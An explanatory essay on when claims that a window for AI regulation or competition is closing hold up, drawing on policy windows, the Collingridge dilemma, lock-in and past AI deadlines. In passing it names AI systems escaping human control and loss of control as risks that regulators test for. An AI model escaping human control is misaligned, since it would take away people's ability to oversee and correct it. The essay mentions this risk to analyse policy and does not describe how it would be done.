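# When claims that an AI window of opportunity is closing are true

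## What people mean when they say the window is closing

A closing-window claim is a claim that an action possible now will become impossible, or much harder, after some date or event. People made such claims about climate change and nuclear weapons long before they made them about AI. By 2026, politicians, executives and researchers were making them about AI laws, the rules AI companies set for themselves, agreements between governments, and safety research. A government that believes such a claim will usually accept a cruder law or a greater risk than it would if it had more time, so it matters whether the claim is true.

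On 12 September 2026 the news site Axios ran a *Behind the Curtain* column headlined "It's not too late". In it, VandeHei (2026) argued that the White House, Congress and the leading AI companies had let the technology grow with no serious effort to control it, and that if they continued, "the chances of AI worst-case scenarios will explode, likely early next year", meaning early 2027. The date reflected a worry that AI might start to improve itself and behave unpredictably. VandeHei wanted a special session of Congress, a governing body able to review models and shut down dangerous ones, and talks with China on a framework like the one for nuclear weapons.

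The forecast includes a date, which most closing-window claims lack. It has no figure for the chances now or after they "explode", and VandeHei credited it to "almost every person we talk to privately who truly understands AI". Nobody outside those conversations can ask the sources which scenario they had in mind, or whether they all had the same one. The phrase "truly understands" also lets the columnist decide whose opinion counts.

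### Opposite policies, same argument

Many people made similar claims that autumn. The headline of former congressman Brad Carson's Fortune essay, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (2026), urged Congress to listen "before it's too late". Shim reported in *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026) that the former vice president named three existential dangers (cyberattacks, AI-enabled weapons and systems that escape human control) in Seoul in October. She said of the chance to put safeguards in place, "My concern is that the window is shutting".

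All of them wanted restraint, but people who want the reverse use the same form of argument. The day after VandeHei's column, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for some guardrails but feared losing the American lead. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", had estimated that lead at six to nine months and said the country could lose it through overregulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

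The official version came a year earlier, in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with "Winning the Race" on its cover and dominance over foreign rivals as its aim. The administration also wanted to turn the country's present advantage in data centers, chips and models into an "enduring global alliance". This implies, without stating it, that the window is closing, because the country would be using an advantage that may not last to secure something that will.

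Europeans who say the window is closing argue that Europe is behind, and they set deadlines. In September 2026 a group that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager gave Europe one year to act and proposed that it hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*, 2026). Technology leaders repeated the warning in November (Euronews, *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing*, 2026). Twelve days later an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Counted from the day of each report, the one-year deadline falls in September 2027 and the envoy's between November 2027 and May 2028. The two estimates may disagree, or "act" and "catch up" may mean different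 things, since Europe would have to act well before it caught up.

The fullest argument of this kind from a company is *2028* (2026), published in May by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American and allied firms design and make the best AI chips, and US export controls limit how many China can buy. Anthropic gives two reasons why Chinese laboratories have stayed close anyway. They get restricted chips by smuggling them or renting data centers abroad, and they use fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic argues that if Washington stopped both, it might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Washington would have to act soon because AI increasingly helps to build AI. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which improve its next models further,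 so an early lead compounds.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* uses the argument's common name, "now or never". Anthropic is more cautious in its summary, where it writes that the window "will not necessarily remain open for long", than in its conclusion, where it writes that this year's decisions will determine the future of the most powerful AI. The company also warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line where there is none. If there is no finish line, a government that missed its chance in 2026 would have lost ground, possibly a lot, but would still be competing. Anthropic itself competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants Washington to restrain.

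An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that three years of tightening chip controls opened no durable gap and may have helped erode the lead they were meant to preserve. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese models that anyone can download went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That growth reflects price as much as ability. It is more telling that Anthropic and its critic agree that the Chinese laboratories kept up, though they disagree about why. The main question is whether the gap would widen if the leaks stopped, which can't be determined from its staying narrow while they continued.

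The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. VandeHei wants a regulator with real power, but he also wants America to win the race and thinks the country "may never have more leverage" over China than now. Anthropic's argument for a lead is partly that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks. Four months after Anthropic made that argument, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

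Some people say the window has already closed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, did not think a pause in development would happen, even though some experts wanted one. Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so delicate that strict rules would stall it. Leach chose representative passages and did not count them, so the study shows that people made these arguments but not how often. Dally's claim is true of published algorithms but not of advanced chips, which are physical objects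 that come from a handful of manufacturers and that the US government already restricts.

### Some terms

The word "window" has a technical sense in political science. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon used "policy window" for a short period in which a new law or program has a real chance of being adopted. He described three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials and the public come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. In the politics stream, elections, public mood and changes of office make politicians willing or unwilling to act. A window opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political willingness are all present, and closes when any one of them is gone.

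In September 2026, for example, public alarm was high and senators had bills ready, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for Congress to act before the November midterm elections "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy was seeking unanimous consent for a narrow bill that would require companies to have an AI "kill switch". He thought any broader AI bill was impossible before the midterms, and probably also in the session between the election and the new Congress.

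A window set by the legislative calendar can open again. The next Congress sits from January 2027, about when VandeHei expects the danger to jump, so the legislative window could reopen just as the one set by the technology closes. People who say "the window is closing" often do not say which window they mean.

Path dependence means that early choices or accidents change which later outcomes are likely. Much of the world runs its trains on rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson built early English railways to the gauge of the local colliery wagonways. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that changing course is impossible or costs more than almost anyone will pay. Spain chose a wider gauge in the 1840s and still uses it on most of its conventional network because converting the track and trains would be enormously expensive. Economists have modeled how this happens, but the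 idea is older than most of their models. Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, until "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes".

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A traveler who pays extra for a refundable ticket is buying option value.

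A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. One example from spring 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second will perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. In arguments about which country leads in AI, "compute" on its own more often means the supply of chips.

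### The Collingridge dilemma

Many closing-window claims about technology rest on an idea that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, people can still change a technology to prevent harm, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that by then "control has become costly and slow".

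Anyone who wants AI rules now can cite the Collingridge dilemma to argue that the ability to steer the technology is shrinking and should be used while it lasts. Anyone who wants to wait can cite it just as fairly, because rules written in ignorance may hit the wrong target, and Collingridge thought that early knowledge does not warrant control. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), presented it as a trade-off between regulating a technology while its bad effects are still hidden and waiting to see them at the risk of losing control. Advocates of a national lead can use the dilemma too, but they treat entrenchment as a goal, while Collingridge saw it as the trouble with mature technologies. Anthropic, for example, recommends "locking in" American AI infrastructure abroad.

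The dilemma is also supposed to apply to pesticides and nuclear power as much as to AI, so no one can use it to work out whether AI will become hard to control in 2027 or in 2040. Whether to wait in a particular case depends on how fast people are learning about the harms compared with how fast correction is getting harder. Waiting a year is sensible if people would learn a great deal and correction would get only a little harder, but not if they would learn little while companies and governments built everything around the present design. "Costly and slow" does not mean impossible, although in the full sentence, which *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* reproduces, Collingridge also calls control "not rarely impossible". The same work denies that this is a true dilemma.

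Collingridge was not so pessimistic about the prospects either. Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite the dilemma but rarely read on to the remedies. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply, to keep several technical options alive, and to favor options with low fixed costs when they could not tell what a correction would cost. Following this advice means losing some economies of scale. Collingridge's warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure, a description that fits modern AI data centers fairly well. Collingridge also listed competition between firms or states as an obstacle to changing course, because rivals try to move faster along the same path and stop looking at others. If that is right, the two kinds of closing-window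 claim interact, because a government that hurries to protect its lead makes it more likely that the people who want to regulate are running out of time.

Opposed camps use the same sentence, so the sentence by itself is no evidence for either. Any given claim may be true, false, or too vague to be either. Kennedy's prediction about Congress was specific enough for events to prove it right or wrong. Dally's claim about the genie is partly false, and it is possible to say which part. VandeHei's claim has a date but no number, so if early 2027 passes quietly, both the columnist and the doubters could feel vindicated. Harris's remark is even harder to test. The dangers on her list may well be real, but "the window is shutting" is too vague for anyone to tell in 2028 whether it has shut.

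## Restating the claim so that it can be checked

A reader can check a claim that a window is closing if the claim specifies the action, who would take it, the date or event that ends the chance, what makes the chance end, and what people lose by being late.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, came close to naming all five when he testified to a French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. He argued that Europeans have two years to organize their demand for electricity and data centers, and that otherwise American firms will buy up the supply, including France's average surplus of about 9 gigawatts (Paperjam, *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*). Europe would then, he said, spend the next decade buying from American and Chinese suppliers (French Tech Journal, *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*). He was vague only about the actor, since "the Europeans"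 could mean companies, national governments or the EU.

Because Mensch named a mechanism, the claim can be checked before May 2028. In 2027 anyone can look up who has signed contracts for French electricity. If American firms hold only a small part of the surplus by then, the window is closing more slowly than Mensch thought, or not at all. Mensch has an interest in the answer, because Mistral wants 1 gigawatt of capacity for itself by 2029.

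### The premises

Once someone has filled in the five parts, the argument for acting now comes down to four premises:

1. The action is possible now.
2. After the date or event, it will be impossible or will cost far more.
3. Nothing that becomes available later can replace it.
4. People know enough now to do it well.

If any one of these is false, the argument fails, though there may be other good reasons to act.

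The first premise is false if the votes or the legal powers are missing, or if the lead time (the time between starting work and having a usable result) is longer than the window. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that some "very scary applications" of AI were two to three years away, and that moving chip production to the United States would take more like five to seven, according to the US Senate's record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Amodei wanted the factories built faster, but on his figures they could not have helped with the first dangers even if Congress had funded them immediately.

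To refute the second premise, someone would have to show that the supposed mechanism isn't operating, or that governments have taken the same action after similar dates at much the same cost. They could refute the third by identifying a substitute. In Mensch's case, France could build more power stations or reserve grid connections for European firms. Either would probably be slower and more expensive than using today's surplus, so missing Mensch's window seems more likely to raise the cost of acting than to make it impossible.

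The fourth premise fails if specialists can't agree on what a rule should require, or if earlier rules of the same kind measured the wrong thing. How much people need to know depends on the action. A legislature can set up an agency, or make companies disclose their tests, while knowing much less than it would need to decide what results should count as a pass. At the 2023 hearing, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wanted a regulatory agency because nobody yet knew what the rules should be in one, two or three years.

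### What kind of closing

In a permanent closing, the action can never achieve its purpose after the date or event. Amodei gave the senators a clear example. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, alter it, and cut off a user who misuses it. Once the company lets people download the model, it can do none of these things with the downloaded copies. It permanently loses control of that model, but it can still keep control of the next one.

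With a rising cost, the action stays possible, but each delay makes it more expensive or less effective. Collingridge's phrase "costly and slow" describes this kind of closing window.

In a temporary closing, the action becomes impossible for a while and then possible again. One example is the technology industry's campaign for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 (Gundani, 2025). In November President Trump told Congress to try again, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In December Republican leaders left the measure out of the annual defense bill, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said "we're still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech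 Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

The delay still hurt the industry. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* counted five lost months and much wasted political capital. Meanwhile, states kept legislating, and Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) expected 17 new AI measures to take effect on New Year's Day alone. Each new law gave Congress one more thing to override, so a window that closes only temporarily can still leave the task harder when it reopens.

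Delay can also do enormous harm while the window stays open. Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. The US Surgeon General endorsed that conclusion in 1964, but Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products until 2009. Smoking killed millions of Americans in between. Yet taxes, advertising limits and smoke-free laws still worked when governments adopted them. The yearly death toll was reason enough to act in 1964, even though it would have been false to say that 1965 was the last chance.

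The distinction affects what a legislator should accept. If delay does steady harm, a legislator can ask whether a better bill next year would save more lives than would be lost by waiting. A legislator who believes the chance will vanish sees no point in waiting, and will vote for the worse bill.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024 Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". The eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026.

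Anthropic named all five parts, some more clearly than others. It already had a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The action it wanted was a simple, narrow law that would make every frontier developer publish such a policy along with its test results, include some way to verify them, and encourage companies to adopt stronger policies. Ideally Congress would pass it, but Anthropic doubted it would act fast enough and named the states as a fallback. It wanted other governments to do the same.

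The chance would end when models could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or began to do damage on their own. To show how fast this was approaching, Anthropic cited a test of real programming problems, on which the best score it mentioned had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. It admitted that it didn't know exactly when the dangers would arrive, so the eighteen months were a judgment. If governments waited, Anthropic expected them to pass "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hamper progress and still fail to prevent disasters.

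Anthropic argued that it would become impossible to regulate before the danger arrived, and that regulating afterwards would go worse. The first claim describes a permanent closing, and the second describes an option that gets worse with delay. Anthropic never argued that regulation itself would become impossible.

By the deadline, California and New York had passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. South Korea's AI Basic Act had come into force in January 2026 (Financial News, 2026). The European Union had adopted its AI Act before Anthropic wrote, and began applying the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The US Congress had passed nothing comparable, so America had state laws, which were the backstop, but not the federal law that was the first choice. The state laws provided much of the transparency that Anthropic had requested but did less to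 strengthen companies' policies.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which dated from April, the last of the eighteen months. According to Anthropic's summary of its proposals, which has the same title, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

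Amodei also explained why an earlier law might have failed. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have imposed pointless duties and missed the worst dangers. Amodei had seen the same problem in Anthropic's own framework, where trivial requirements could take up nearly all the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were left out. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's framework.

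Amodei now wants binding tests in which outside experts would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) concedes that dangerous models may come to need less training compute, and that a threshold based on what a model can do might then make more sense.

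On one reading, the window was still open when the deadline passed. No government lost the power to regulate on 1 May 2026, and the proposals under discussion in June were better informed than those of 2024. Amodei called the essay's last section "A window of opportunity" because visible risks, economic disruption and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act. If this reading is right, the deadline was wrong, and the fourth premise may also have been false in 2024 for anything stronger than disclosure.

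The other reading takes "proactive" literally. Governments had a chance to put binding tests in place before a model could find vulnerabilities in every major operating system, and by the end of April they had missed it. Amodei worried that governments' first moves were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview voluntarily, and another company might not have.

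The second reading is closer to what Anthropic wrote, but it holds only for cyberattacks. Amodei thought biological risks might come soon and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after, so in June there was still a chance to prevent those. A separate claim for each danger, with its own date, would have been better. Anthropic's 2024 window was the time left before the danger arrived, while Amodei's 2026 window was a policy window in Kingdon's sense, which the arrival of the danger had helped to open. A government could therefore miss the first window and still act in good time for the second.

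Amodei's account of 2023 leaves out his own advice to the Senate that July. The *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* records him recommending that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release. That is close to what he proposes now, and if Congress had followed his advice then, it would have passed the sort of law that his essay calls premature. He warned the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and that without better measurement the rules would be "a rubber stamp", but he was still sure enough to tell them that "it has to happen fast".

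### Other deadlines

Amodei also told the senators that he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", because he thought biological risks were likely in two to three years. Almost three years later, his essay still put those risks in the near future. His forecast was therefore somewhat early, but only mildly wrong, because he had described a "substantial risk" and not a certainty. The danger from cyberattacks arrived first, which helps his later argument, since a law built around biology in 2023 could easily have neglected them.

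Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said in June 2023 that there were two years to build a framework to control and regulate large models, according to VOI's *UK Artificial Intelligence Team Advisor*. Two years later Britain had no such law, although the EU did. Models had become far more capable, as Clifford expected, but governments could still regulate them, so the claim was false if it meant that those two years were the last chance to do so. Many readers saw a much more frightening version in headlines such as The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023). Clifford said that such headlines did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

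Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted America to guard its lead in AI. In a June 2024 essay, he wrote that the failure to protect research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) "will be irreversible soon". He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he was also an AI investor. The period ended in June 2026, but the public can't check the claim because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

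A scorecard of his forecasts, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades a related prediction as wrong, though it doesn't grade the leak itself. Aschenbrenner expected freely downloadable models to fade and American secrecy to secure a durable lead. By mid-2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were about three to six months behind the leading closed ones. A leak, distillation and the Chinese laboratories' own inventions might each explain part of that. The small gap also weakens the case for calling the harm from a leak "irreversible". If rivals can catch up within months by several routes, a stolen secret does real but temporary harm by shortening America's lead by some months.

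Advocates of speed also move their deadlines. In March 2026 South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the next two to three years would decide the global competition in AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyunghoon*, which spells his name differently. In July he told data-center companies that the country had a "golden time" of three to five years (Money Today, 2026). In four months, the earliest deadline had moved from March 2028 to July 2029. Bae may have meant different contests, one over models and one over the country's standing as a digital power. Neither deadline has arrived, and he named no event that would show the contest was over.

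None of the deadlines that have passed and can be scored marked the point when governments lost the power to act. These few cases aren't a fair sample. The Aschenbrenner scorecard warns that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Clifford and Amodei can be proved wrong because they gave dates, whereas someone who only says that time is running out will never appear on a list of failed forecasts.

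### Why false alarms prove little about a danger that comes once

A run of missed deadlines doesn't show that the danger isn't real. Climate forecasts offer a longer record. *Apocalypse now* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) studied predictions of climate catastrophe. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them, or 61%, had passed without the predicted catastrophe, according to the University of Bath's *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left* (2024). About 43% of the forecasts in the collection mentioned no uncertainty.

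The more likely a forecast said a disaster was, the more a quiet year, one without the disaster, counts against it. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so someone who warned of the danger every January would probably have ten false alarms to explain, even though the danger was real. If the yearly chance were only 1%, the chance of ten quiet years would be about 90%. Ten quiet years should therefore move someone who at first thought the two figures equally likely only from 50% to about 60% confidence in the lower one. But they would refute a forecaster who gave a 90% chance every year, because if that forecast were right, the probability of ten quiet years would be one in ten billion.

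If a forecast of a disaster that kills everyone came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record of such forecasts can contain only failures, whether or not the danger is real. As Rode and Fischbeck wrote, apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". They also found that forecasts which mention uncertainty have a smaller presence online. The public therefore mostly hears overconfident versions, such as Clifford's headlines, which are also the easiest to refute when years pass without a disaster.

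This defense doesn't cover every missed deadline. A large cyberattack would leave plenty of people to report it, and a closed legislative window usually opens again, so forecasters who are repeatedly wrong about those should lose credibility. Even when the danger could come only once, a string of missed dates is a good reason to distrust the forecaster's next date, though not to think the danger is small.

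Anyone predicting the end of the world could use the same excuse forever if the prediction can't be checked. Forecasters can make a prediction checkable by giving a probability and naming something that people would see beforehand. Amodei partly did so in 2023, when he told senators that making a biological weapon involves some steps that nobody can learn from Google or a textbook, that the AI tools of the time could fill in some of them, and that models two or three years later might fill in all of them. Testers with the right clearance can check how many of those steps current models fill in without waiting for an attack.

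## Finding what would close the window

For the second premise of a closing-window claim to be true, something has to remove the option, or make it much harder to take, before the deadline. People can usually see signs of this beforehand. Most such claims rely on one or more of six mechanisms. Some things can't be recalled once they are released. Options that are already common attract more users. Groups that benefit from the present arrangement defend it. Precedents and legal defaults carry over from one decision to the next. Some work takes years to finish. And the public loses interest. Only the first reliably closes a window for good. Long lead times can permanently close the window for dealing with a particular danger, while the others mostly make acting harder or close the window temporarily.

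### Things nobody can recall

In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in the sugar fields of Queensland to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles but spread across the north of the country. Until the release, Australia could keep cane toads out by doing nothing. The release ended that option, because nobody has found a way to get rid of the toads.

The sign that something would close the window is that it leaves copies or offspring that the people who released them can't collect or disable. A carmaker can recall faulty cars because it can trace them, but nobody can recall downloaded AI models, published instructions or stolen secrets.

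A window of this kind closes when something is released, so anyone who predicts a closing date needs evidence that a release will happen by then. The release ends only the chance to control the thing itself. Australians can still fence toads away from water, and a government that can't recall a dangerous recipe may still be able to restrict the ingredients.

The mechanism supports holding back much more strongly than hurrying, because a laboratory can postpone a release and still go ahead next year, but it can't undo a release.

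### Growing returns to what is already common

Many things become more useful as more people use them. A telephone is of little use to someone whose friends don't have one. The more common option therefore attracts more new users, which makes it more common still. Economists call this pattern increasing returns.

A simple model, the Pólya urn, shows why timing matters so much here. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this thousands of times. Red's share swings widely at first and then settles, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Before the first draw, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the average is 50%.

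Now suppose someone adds one extra red ball at the start, so that the urn holds two red and one white, and red's share is 67%. The next draw has a two in three chance of raising that share to 75% (three balls of four) and a one in three chance of lowering it to 50% (two of four), which averages to 67%. Every later draw also leaves the average unchanged, so the one extra ball raises red's expected final share by 17 points, from 50% to 67%.

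If the urn already holds fifty balls of each color, one extra red ball raises red's expected share only to 51/101, or 50.5%. Intervening is still possible, but reaching 67% would now take fifty extra red balls, fifty times as many as at the start. Chance also has less effect on the outcome. Starting from fifty of each, red will end up with between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20.

Both colors survive in this urn because the chance of drawing red is exactly red's share. If being common brings a bigger advantage than that, one color can take over. For example, if the chances are proportional to the squares of the shares, red with 60% of the balls is drawn 69% of the time, so its share tends to keep growing. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) cites a theorem about such urns by the economist Brian Arthur and two colleagues. If returns grow without limit, one color's share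 will approach 100% with probability one, but nobody can say beforehand which color.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed that this can happen even when every buyer chooses sensibly. In its model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each purchase of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers.

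In an invented example, a buyer values the technology he prefers at 10 and the other at 5, and each technology is worth 1 more for every person who has already bought it. At first everyone buys what they prefer. Once A is six purchases ahead, even the people who prefer B get more from A, so everyone buys A from then on. With these numbers, it takes 36 purchases on average for one technology to win, and a technology that gets three ahead has a 75% chance of winning. Whether the window is still open depends on the size of the lead, so an observer can infer very little from the date alone.

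After that point, small subsidies have no effect. When A is 20 ahead, a buyer who likes B would need a subsidy of more than 15 to choose it. At 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 95. But Arthur noted that a large enough subsidy would swing the market and drive out the leader. So even in the model that made lock-in famous, the window never shuts completely, although reopening it takes a larger subsidy with every sale. And if returns level off, as they do when users have little left to learn, both technologies can share the market.

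The clearest sign of growing returns is that people choose the common option even though they prefer another. For example, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railway lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favored a different one. A large market share is weaker evidence, because buyers may simply like the product.

The quick rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter is evidence against lock-in, because it would be hard to explain if users were stuck with their first choice. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so other users may switch less readily. An early lead may also bring greater returns in AI research than in the use of AI. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says that a lead in chips compounds. If it is right, the gap between the leader and the rest should widen without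 further help from governments.

### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David, an economic historian at Stanford, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard because the machine's type arms kept jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and other makers soon offered typewriters with different layouts. Some of these typewriters had no type arms to jam.

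Late in that decade people began to type by touch, using a method adapted to Remington's QWERTY layout. Typists then had a reason to learn QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices had a reason to buy them because typists knew the layout. Manufacturers could cheaply change their keys to suit typists, who couldn't easily relearn a layout, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival designs began offering QWERTY too.

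David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly faster one in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments during the Second World War suggested that its speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, described problems with the Navy's experiment comparing the two. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies, and reportedly ran the experiment himself. The experiment compared the first test with the last for typists who switched to Dvorak's layout, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for those who stayed with QWERTY. Averaging the early tests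 alone cut QWERTY's measured improvement by almost half.

A government experiment in the 1950s favored QWERTY over Dvorak. Ten typists retraining on Dvorak needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who practiced on QWERTY. The groups were small, but they were comparable, unlike those in the Navy's trial.

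Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why large offices would have ignored an investment that paid for itself in ten days. David's earlier explanation was that employers gain little by teaching a skill that typists can take to another firm. That would explain why firms passed up training that took years to pay off, but not training that paid off in ten days, because hardly any typists would have left by then.

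Later research has mostly supported them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory markets that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up to see whether buyers would stay with an inferior product. Hossain and Morgan found no examples. This is only modest evidence, because people in a laboratory have no careers or factories tied to the product.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) disputes that QWERTY was an accident. It reports that typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have made neighboring typewriter arms strike one after the other, and so risk jamming, 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout, so Sholes had solved the jamming problem very well. Computers have no arms to jam, so the count doesn't show that QWERTY is the best layout today, but nobody has produced good evidence that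 typists lose much by using it. Both sides accept that the case shows an early choice can outlive its purpose by a century, but it is poor evidence that such a choice does serious harm.

### A test for lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it. In the third, people knew of a better alternative and could feasibly have adopted it, at the start or later, but didn't.

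Suppose a law's compute threshold goes out of date. That is second-degree path dependence if nobody knew of a better measure when the legislature voted. It becomes third-degree if someone later finds a better measure and the legislature keeps the old threshold even though it could switch without undue difficulty.

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that the third degree was rare in markets because anyone who knows of a better product can profit by getting people to switch. The product's owner can sell it cheaply to the first buyers and earn the money back from later ones. An early lead is also less secure than it is in the urn model. Sony's Betamax video recorder reached American shops about two years before VHS, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving. VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer, although many people believe that Betamax was better and lost through bad luck.

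Replacing an arrangement after it has been locked in will still be worthwhile if somebody knows of a better alternative and its benefits outweigh the expense and disruption of switching later. Someone may have to organize the switch, though. Drivers can't change sides of the road one at a time, but in 1967 the Swedish government moved all of them from the left to the right on a single morning. If the expense and disruption would outweigh the benefits, the window really is closing. If nobody knows of a better alternative yet, a government that hurries to lock one in has to guess which to choose.

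The size of the improvement also matters. A beginner can learn one keyboard about as easily as another, but a trained typist has to retrain. So a slightly better layout would have been worth adopting in 1880 but not in 1910, while one that doubled everyone's speed would have been worth adopting in either year. In a market, lock-in is much more likely to preserve a standard that is a little worse than the alternatives than one that is terrible, so someone who warns that a bad standard will last should also say how bad it is.

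### Why politics is stickier, and who profits

That reassurance depends on people being able to make money by correcting a mistake, which they usually can't do in politics. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argued that political choices reinforce themselves at least as often as economic ones and are often harder to reverse. Nobody can patent a better constitution and sell it, and citizens can't opt out of a bad law the way an employee with a bad boss can look for another job.

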